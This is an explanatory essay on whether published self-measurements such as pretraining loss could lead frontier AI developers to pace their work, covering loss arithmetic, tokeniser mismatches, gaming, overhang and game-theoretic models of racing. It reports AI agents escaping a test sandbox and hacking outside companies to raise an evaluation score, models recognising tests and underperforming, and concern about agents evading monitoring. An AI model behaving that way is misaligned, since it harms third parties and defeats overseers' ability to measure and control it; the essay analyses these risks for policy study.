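# Whether shared self-measurement of dangerous capabilities could induce restraint among AI developers

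## The proposal and the ways it might work

Companies that train advanced AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also keep internal records of how well training is going, which they have rarely shared. In the autumn of 2026 two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, began to publish internal measurements of how fast their models and research were advancing, and senior people at both argued that such figures could help the industry slow down. That effect is uncertain. Self-measurement has had mixed results among farmers, fishing crews and whole industries, which were doing it long before AI companies, and a company that sees from the figures that a rival is close behind may well speed up.

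The question took its present form on November 22, 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, measured before later training. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measures. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea within hours. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*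 (2026). He welcomed shared measures but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding exploitable software flaws, helping to make biological weapons, or automating AI research so far that people lose track of it. Some of these abilities can be tested directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and testers compare the groups' success rates. Pretraining loss is a much less specific measure. It tracks a model's general capability, and its relevance to danger depends on Pachocki's view that surprising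 new abilities come mainly from progress in predicting text.

Restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing a step in training, internal use or release that the developer could otherwise take. A company that postpones a model because its chips arrived late is therefore not exercising restraint. Pacing is restraint meant to slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He said explicitly that he did not mean a halt to training.

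Self-measurement means that a developer measures its own models or activity. Under outside verification, someone the developer does not control checks the result, with enough access to notice if it is wrong or flattering. A developer can do both. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In the same document, the company said it would bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor such metrics. Amodei calls these people embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. He regards them as the key to verifying any commitment on pacing, and points to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes station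 inside banks.

Six AI companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which leaned towards self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, bluntly summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

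### Measuring, publishing and agreeing

People discussing the proposal often conflate three things a developer can do separately: measure dangerous capabilities, publish the results, and agree with other developers on what it must do if it gets a given result.

Measurements often go unpublished, and this can happen even when an outsider makes them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent part of the autumn of 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the missing material.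 Readers therefore know that an independent group made the assessment and roughly how much is missing, which is much better than nothing but much less informative than a published number.

A developer can also publish its measurements without promising anything. Anthropic offered its September figures as a way for the public to see inside the company, and said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, which implies that the coordination would come from something other than the figures. A safety framework can bind a developer without requiring it to publish its results. Several developers have written such frameworks, which, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and connect test results to decisions about development or release.

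The hard part is the agreement, which needs a measure, a value at which the obligation begins, a condition that ends it, and someone to judge whether either has been reached. Pachocki offered a candidate measure and one example of a condition. He mentioned a range of loss in which he expects further transformative capabilities, but did not say the limit should be there. Critics objected that Anthropic and OpenAI models split text into pieces of different sizes, so their raw scores can't be compared directly. Several people from OpenAI replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that adjusting the scores would be easy. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports this exchange with some impatience, because the reply left others to explain how the rule would have to change to be fair. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting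 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that Pachocki names no adjudicator, but they support the idea provided that a reasonable third party does the judging.

It is also somewhat unclear whether labs would commit jointly or separately. Pachocki wrote of an industry standard, while in Kaplan's restatement each lab could use the measure and adopt the limits individually. The difference matters because Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination on pacing are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back. Labs could make separate promises more easily than a joint one, but they could probably also drop them more easily.

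### Four routes from a number to restraint

Sharing self-measurements of dangerous capabilities could lead a developer to hold back through at least four mechanisms. They depend on different people seeing the results, and they fail in different ways.

Measurement may show a developer that its own model is dangerous, which could lead to restraint without pressure from rivals or the public if the developer is willing to stop. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The new knowledge led to restraint, though it came from a breach rather than a measurement. Sharing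 could spread such a lesson to other developers, and Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. However, tests only detect the abilities they are designed to detect. Pachocki himself says he does not know what the next abilities he expects will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today.

Measurement may instead reassure a developer about its rivals. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI. The signatories acknowledged that no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Taken at face value, this means that some developers would slow down if they were confident that the others were doing so too, and credible measurements of rivals' progress could give them that confidence. Credibility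 is hard to establish because the developer with the most to hide also produces the figure. The measurements must also be reassuring, and OpenAI's curve was not, since Larsen and colleagues see in it a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Whether a rival responds to such news by holding back or speeding up depends on what it stands to gain from each, which is a question for game theory.

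Publication may also expose a developer to pressure from staff, customers and governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so, and he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. He adds that publishing detailed risk analyses improves public oversight. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, so it deserves some skepticism, but the mechanism is plausible and easy to set off. There was a possible small example after Pachocki's post. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores as well, and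 four days later Anthropic did. The timing does not prove that outside calls played a part, and what followed was more publication, not less training. Capability scores are also an awkward way to shame developers because they serve as advertising, and a curve that alarms safety researchers may please investors.

Finally, a reading may trigger a limit that developers agreed on beforehand, which is the route Pachocki has in mind. This is attractive because the developer makes the decision before it has a tempting new model in hand or knows whom the rule will hurt. Although crossing the limit should settle the matter, developers are likely to argue about the measurement instead. Larsen and colleagues note that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model much weaker, so the limit would depend on either good faith or competent auditors who read the training code and data.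 Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment under Davidmanheim's post, also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find out soon. If he is right, developers who took the limit seriously could wait a very long time, and developers who expected this would be slow to sign.

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, but they can also undermine each other. A developer that fears pressure has a reason to withhold a measurement that would have reassured a rival. If it knows that a bad result will trigger a limit, it also has a reason to test less thoroughly.

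### Ten farmers and one aquifer

People have long faced a similar problem with groundwater. An aquifer is a common-pool resource, which means it is hard to keep people from using it and each user leaves less for the others. Suppose ten farmers pump from one aquifer, and rain replaces what they use as long as each waters only one field. Watering a second field would earn a farmer $300 a season, but the extra pumping would lower the water table and add $50 to each farmer's pumping costs, including his own.

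If only one farmer waters a second field, he gains $250 and his nine neighbours lose $450 between them. If all ten do it, each earns $300 but loses $500, leaving him $200 worse off. Yet no farmer would be better off stopping alone, because he would give up $300 to save $50. Each does best when he waters a second field and the others do not. Benefiting from other people's restraint without showing any is called free-riding.

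Much of the farmers' trouble is that they cannot see how deep the water lies, and cannot easily see what a neighbour pumps at night. Measurement might help them in all the ways described above. A gauge in the well would show a farmer that his own supply is failing, and meters on the pumps would show him whether the others are keeping to one field. Posting everyone's readings on a board in the village would embarrass the heavy users. The farmers might also agree in advance that nobody waters a second field once the level falls below twenty metres.

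Frontier AI developers are in a similar position to groundwater users. They face a shared danger, each gains privately from continuing, and most of what they do happens out of view. Groundwater is also an especially useful comparison because people have tried such interventions there for years, with measurable results. But AI differs from groundwater in several ways, and most of them make the AI problem harder.

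One difference is that a race rewards whoever comes first. A farmer who overpumps gains only one more field's harvest, while a developer that pulls ahead may win a large part of a market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a total market of $30 trillion while calling for a slower pace. According to Axios, a lab or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. The race also makes sharing measurements risky, because they can help competitors. Reading a neighbour's meter doesn't help a farmer pump faster, but Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

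An aquifer benefits when a farmer leaves water in the ground, but when an AI developer holds off on training a model, its researchers may go on finding better methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that this can create an overhang, meaning unused progress that builds up during a limit and that a company can use quickly when the limit ends or when it decides to break it.

Harm from AI could also come faster than the loss of a water table, which usually sinks over seasons and gives farmers time to look, argue and cut back. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, Pachocki warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. Amodei feared in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked machines,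 at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That forecast may be wrong. But if the first unmistakable sign of danger is the disaster itself, developers cannot learn their limits as farmers can, by overshooting a little and correcting. Unlike measuring a water table, testing AI also carries some risk of causing the harm it is meant to detect. OpenAI's agents broke into those other companies during a cybersecurity evaluation, in an attempt to raise their score.

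The last difference is who bears the harm. The overpumping farmer in the example bears a tenth of the harm he causes, and the ten farmers together bear all of it, so an agreement that suits the ten also protects the aquifer. Frontier developers do not bear all the harm they cause, even collectively. Hugging Face and Modal Labs had no part in OpenAI's test, and the victims of a larger failure would mostly be people who work for no AI company. Developers could measure honestly, trust each other completely and still settle on a limit that is too loose for everyone else. Karpf's question of whether the industry should be permitted to police itself is fundamentally about this difference, and better measurement does not resolve it.

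## What AI developers would measure, and how the numbers mislead

Pretraining loss gives developers a single measure of how far their models have progressed. Companies already compute it throughout the first stage of training, which is designed to reduce it, and they can do so before anyone has devised tests for particular skills. But it measures how well a model predicts text, which is only an indirect indicator of how much harm the model could do. Measures more closely tied to danger are harder to calculate and easier to dispute.

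### Pretraining loss

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. To find the loss, testers run the model over text it did not see in training and note the probability it gave to each token that really did come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester supplies the first three words and looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

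$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave token x_i after reading the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave each a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. A correct token given a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the sum, as much as ten tokens given a probability of one half.

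Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the pretraining loss, so log-perplexity and pretraining loss are the same quantity. At a loss of 0.99, perplexity is about 2.7, as if the model were choosing each time among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki describes this kind of training as building a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent. A computer can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts better can store the same text in less space. A loss of 0.99 is 1.4 bits per token, and a loss of 0.69 is one bit. He thinks the techniques of modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from this process.

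### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki's graph covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model. OpenAI scored them on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The company has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At about 0.76, models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki extrapolates from this progress and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37%. A model in that range would give it about 50%, but there is no known reason why anything special should happen at that point.

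He also expects developers' current auditing methods to get worse over the same period, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. This is why his example of a milestone concerns monitoring: finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. After reaching it, developers would set another limit further on. He also wants them to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses them. He argues that loss suits this scheme because it works as a benchmark however much of the research AI has taken over.

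METR staff analysed the graph two days after it came out. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. For a developer at 0.76, a limit at 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, would be almost three years away at the old rate and less than five months away at the new one.

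The steep line warrants some caution because it rests on the few models that OpenAI released in 2026, and Cotra and Denain left the internal model out of the fit. The horizontal axis shows release dates, so a company that merely shortened the wait between training and release would seem to be speeding up. Raschka wants the same plot against the computing power used in training, because readers can't otherwise tell larger training runs from better methods. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also reports that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Only a large error could produce a sevenfold change, so the acceleration is probably real, but the exact slope is a weak basis for estimating dates.

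### Models with the same loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit. The first of the three drawbacks he gives is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. In this later stage, developers reward outputs that score well, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. Pachocki had conceded much of this. He listed loss's failure to account for advances outside pretraining as one challenge, and noted that letting a model reason in writing before it answers does not lower its perplexity.

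Kaplan's example of the problem is Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, tabulates his figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a similar index with a range of uncertainty, which allows an outside check.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index (range) |
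|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 (none given) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | nearly the same | 133 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
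| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, although their losses differ by only 0.002. On Epoch's index the gap is about 18 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Loss is also a poor guide to GPT-4.5's capability, since GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

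The three Claude models show the same pattern with a smaller gap. Epoch's ranges for the October 2024 model and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet overlap slightly, so the OpenAI models are the better evidence.

The two kinds of measure also give different dates for when AI progress sped up. Starting in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two years. OpenAI's loss shows hardly any of this acceleration. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they are almost three years apart. A regulator who had watched only the loss curve would have noticed the acceleration nearly two years late.

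The units of a capability index come from modelling choices, much as IQ points do, so ten points in one part of the scale may not represent the same amount of ability as ten points in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 exactly 150, neither with a range, which suggests that Epoch used them to fix the scale. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as fast in Epoch's points, and the ordering of the models is more reliable than the distances between them.

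Kaplan also warns that if a limit stops developers from lowering their loss, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The worry is plausible because rewarding a model for high scores can teach it to get them in ways nobody intended. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, they were trying to raise their score.

Larsen and colleagues accept the factual part of this. They think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. But they see this as a reason to add more limits, while Kaplan's warning implies that a limit on loss alone could leave the world worse off than no limit. The disagreement depends on whether a given gain in ability is riskier when it comes from reinforcement learning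 than from pretraining. The published figures cannot settle that because they measure the models' abilities but not their behavior.

Kaplan proposes tracking general capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is accelerating AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and other developers, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. The ability to evade monitoring indicates danger much more directly than anything on the loss curve, but nobody yet knows how to reduce it to an agreed number. According to oaoage, Kaplan concedes that the evidence so far is preliminary and circumstantial and that there is no solid science of alignment.

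### Numbers in different units

Loss is an average per token, and developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers test their models on the same 1,000-character text. The first developer cuts it into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80. The second cuts it into 320 shorter tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.70.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
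|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.200 |
| Second developer | 320 | 0.70 | 224 | 0.224 |

The second model looks better per token but is worse at predicting the text as a whole. Its tokens are shorter, so each is easier to guess, but there are more of them. Under a common limit of 0.75 per token, the second developer would have to stop, while the first could continue even though its model is better.

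The two companies are in roughly this position. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. The companies also test on different texts, because each uses its own private code. According to oaoage, Kaplan's answer is that readers can compare only the slopes of the curves. But even the slopes are not quite comparable. If both developers in the example cut their total loss by a tenth, the first developer's figure falls by 0.08 and the second's by 0.07, so comparing percentage changes would be fairer.

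Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens fixes the arithmetic. It is harder to correct for companies using different test texts, though Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could quite easily assemble a shared test set for all of them. The third party would have to keep the set secret from every developer, because a model trained on the test text will predict it very well. A company could instead test on its private code, which rivals cannot train on, but outsiders could not check whether the company had trained on it. The choice of text also affects what the number measures. A model that predicts one kind of text well may not do so with another, so one company's software is a poor test for dangerous knowledge of biology.

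OpenAI's own series may contain a similar mismatch. Mowshowitz is concerned that the graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to guess. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would be an artefact. But the change came well before 2026, so it does little to explain the steep part of the curve.

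### Measuring the research instead of the model

Anthropic's three September 2026 measures cover oversight of agents, computing power and AI's share of research. They describe the company's work rather than its models. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also set out its methods so that other developers could use them.

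The share of research that AI performs is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Suppose a team used to make 100 useful changes to its software each month. It now makes the same 100 by hand and accepts 900 more from AI, of which 50 are useful. AI's share of the changes is 90%, but the team's useful output has risen by only half. A commenter on the same blog objected that the fraction of work done by AI also ignores how having AI changes what work a company does.

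It is also hard to tell how much faster staff would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress by speeding up its staff would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) interprets this as a staff speed-up of about 40 times, and guesses that 5 times would be enough. A model of AI timelines from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and colleagues' group, would put the required speed-up at around 8 times. A published figure for staff productivity could therefore alarm one reader and reassure another, even if both trusted it. Seeing more of the evidence does not necessarily help. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of what it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own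 researchers were also very uncertain.

AI's share of the work is more useful as a warning that people may be losing control. Anthropic says it worries that AI will move from collaborating with people to making the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, and that people will then fail to understand how dangerous the resulting models are. A rising share could give early warning of this shift if the measure separates decisions from routine coding.

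Of the three measures, oversight of agents bears most directly on safety. Anthropic measures it because agents now delegate dozens of tasks to other agents, and people can lose track of what those agents are doing. With poor oversight, harmful actions could go unnoticed, whatever the pace of research. A good score is harder to interpret, because people may be examining what agents do or approving long lists of actions without reading them. A developer under pressure can improve the number by approving faster. The score also covers only the company's safeguards, not how much harm its models could do if those safeguards failed.

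Computing power, by contrast, may be the best of these measures for confirming that a company has kept a promise. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. It shows how much a company could speed up and where it is placing its effort. But it does not distinguish a harmless product from a dangerous one, and it is becoming less closely tied to progress. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because a large part of the acceleration seems to come from using the same hardware more efficiently. A company could therefore report accurately that its computing power had not changed and still advance quickly.

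### Gaming and overhang

A limit on loss gives a developer that wants to keep going a reason to make its model look worse than it is, whereas with test scores the incentive is usually to look better. Doing badly on purpose is easy. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives probability zero to any token with a Z in it, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite.

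Anyone would notice that, but smaller distortions can also push a model's score out of the range. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.69, inside Pachocki's range, and its developer makes it give one in every hundred correct tokens a probability a thousand times too low. Each of those tokens adds 6.9 to the total loss, so the average rises by 0.069 and the model scores 0.76, well outside the range. If the affected tokens concern layout or spelling, users may never notice.

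To catch this, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train the model further to draw out abilities the developer has hidden. They admit that it may not always be clear what counts as cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, but its loss would then no longer be comparable with its earlier scores. Kaplan's remaining drawback is similar, since the training set-up and the test format can both change the figure. An honest developer would make such choices anyway, but a limit would give it a reason to prefer those that raise the number.

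Overhang is a problem even if everyone is honest, because loss doesn't reflect methods that a company has found but not yet used. Suppose developers agree to stop at 0.76 for six months while their researchers keep improving methods fast enough to lower loss by 0.156 a year, the recent rate at OpenAI. When the limit ends, the next model could score about 0.68. It would pass through Pachocki's whole range in one step, and nobody would have studied a model at 0.74 or 0.71. This assumes that all of the recent progress came from methods, which is too strong, but even part of that progress would be enough to cause trouble. Someone could also steal or leak the methods during the pause, which could help a developer that had never agreed to stop.

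Larsen and colleagues point out that almost any way of slowing AI has this defect. Companies that move computing power from capability research to safety can move it back, and companies that delay releases accumulate stronger models in-house. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and there may be no burst if developers lift the limit gradually or never lift it. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods as well as the training runs. That would address the problem directly, but developers would also have to measure and disclose their ideas, which they guard more closely than scores.

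### Where danger begins

Even with perfectly comparable and honestly reported loss figures, developers would not know where to stop. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People learned that a loss of 0.76 went with new mathematics only after a model had reached that loss. Pachocki extrapolated his range from that kind of experience. The weaknesses he lists for his measure include its detachment from practical tests and an "unknown floor", which presumably means that some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how low loss can go.

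The size of an improvement depends on the floor, the lowest possible loss. If the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove almost half of the removable error. If it were 0.20, the same step would remove an eighth. Both floors are invented, but the published curve is compatible with either. This uncertainty could also make developers less willing to stop, since laboratory experiments suggest that groups find it harder to avoid a disaster when they don't know where it begins.

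Direct tests of dangerous capabilities are more relevant than loss, because they measure whether a model can do the harmful thing, but they are becoming less reliable. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that does may behave better than it would in ordinary use or perform below its ability. A poor result then shows only that the model did not display the ability. Loss is probably less affected, because testers compute it from a model's predictions of ordinary text, before the later training that shapes its behaviour, but it is only loosely connected to danger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that would let AI speed up AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve.

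Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, even a simple rule against training any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They rank it below other ways of pacing, and would like it much better if it also held back unused methods. They expect people to notice blatant gaming, after which developers could amend the rule. A weak standard might crowd out a stronger one, but they think the value of having any real standard, to which others could add further limits, probably outweighs that risk.

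They argue that the unknown danger level hardly matters for now. In their view, safeguards, security and society are already unprepared, so developers should slow down now, and any limit near today's models will do. The argument is sound if one accepts the premise, but a developer that thinks its current models are safe enough has no reason to accept it, and seeing the loss curve will not change that.

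## What game theory says about seeing a rival's progress

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when news of a rival's progress gives a developer reason to slow down and when to speed up. Much depends on the payoffs and on how long the developer would take to notice a rival breaking a promise.

### The same choices in two games

Suppose two developers each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one developer's payoffs in two games. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

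| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game: restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 5 | 1 |

In an assurance game, each party prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Suppose a developer's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if only its rival does, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore at least as good when p is two thirds or more. At 60%, racing has the higher expected payoff (2.6 against 2.4), and at 70%, holding back does (2.8 against 2.7).

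Credible data can raise a developer's confidence in its rival's restraint above that threshold without being conclusive. A developer that starts out 50% confident needs a report that is twice as likely to come from a restrained rival as from a racing one. If it starts at 20%, the report must be eight times as likely. Evidence of racing is just as powerful, because a developer that trusted its rival does better to race too once it sees the rival racing.

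In the prisoner's dilemma, if a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint has an expected value of 3p and racing has an expected value of 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Racing is better by 1 + p, so the developer does better by racing however likely its rival is to hold back. Reassurance slightly increases the incentive to race, because the gain from racing rises from 1 if the rival is sure to race to 2 if it is sure to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point that evaluating the risk of one's own models loses much of its value if a developer cannot restrain capability.

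### Which game developers are playing

The heads of two AI companies have described something like an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so," and Dario Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from going further. When the risk is high, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

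*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a country that pauses alone loses ground. This result is almost an assumption, because the payoff has no term for a disaster that would hurt both sides. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that both sides would do much better under mutual restraint than by racing. On that view, the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, and verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

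Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think the harm from losing control would be small compared with the value of winning, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when neither is ahead. If they expect greater harm, they can end up in a trust game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. If they expect even greater harm, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. A bigger advantage for the winner makes a pause harder to sustain.

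Developers act on the harm they expect from racing, and measurement can change that expectation. Suppose tests persuade both developers in the prisoner's dilemma above that each will lose an expected 3 points if either of them races. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, but racing alone is now worth 2, mutual racing −2 and restraining alone −3. This is an assurance game, and a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. Evidence about a model's danger can therefore make evidence about a rival useful when it wasn't before.

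Shared measurement can induce restraint only if the developers themselves expect to suffer enough of the harm, and even then it may not. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI (AI with general human-level ability) has a negative expected value for them.

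### Promises and the time it takes to catch a cheat

AI companies train one model after another, so a developer that breaks a promise can expect its rivals to stop keeping theirs. That prospect can sustain restraint in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not in a single round.

Let T be the payoff per period from racing alone (the temptation), R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual racing. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a developer values a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks the contest may end soon. Suppose both developers hold back until one sees the other cheating, after which both race forever. Suppose also that cheating takes k periods to detect.

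A cheat receives T for k periods and P from then on. Averaged over time with later periods discounted, this is worth T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, compared with R for a developer that keeps its promise. Restraint therefore holds if

$$d^k \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the right-hand side is 0.5. If a developer detects cheating after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, d must be at least about 0.84, and if it takes twelve, about 0.94. When the only reason to discount the future is that the race may end, the condition requires at least an even chance that the race is still open when the cheating is detected.

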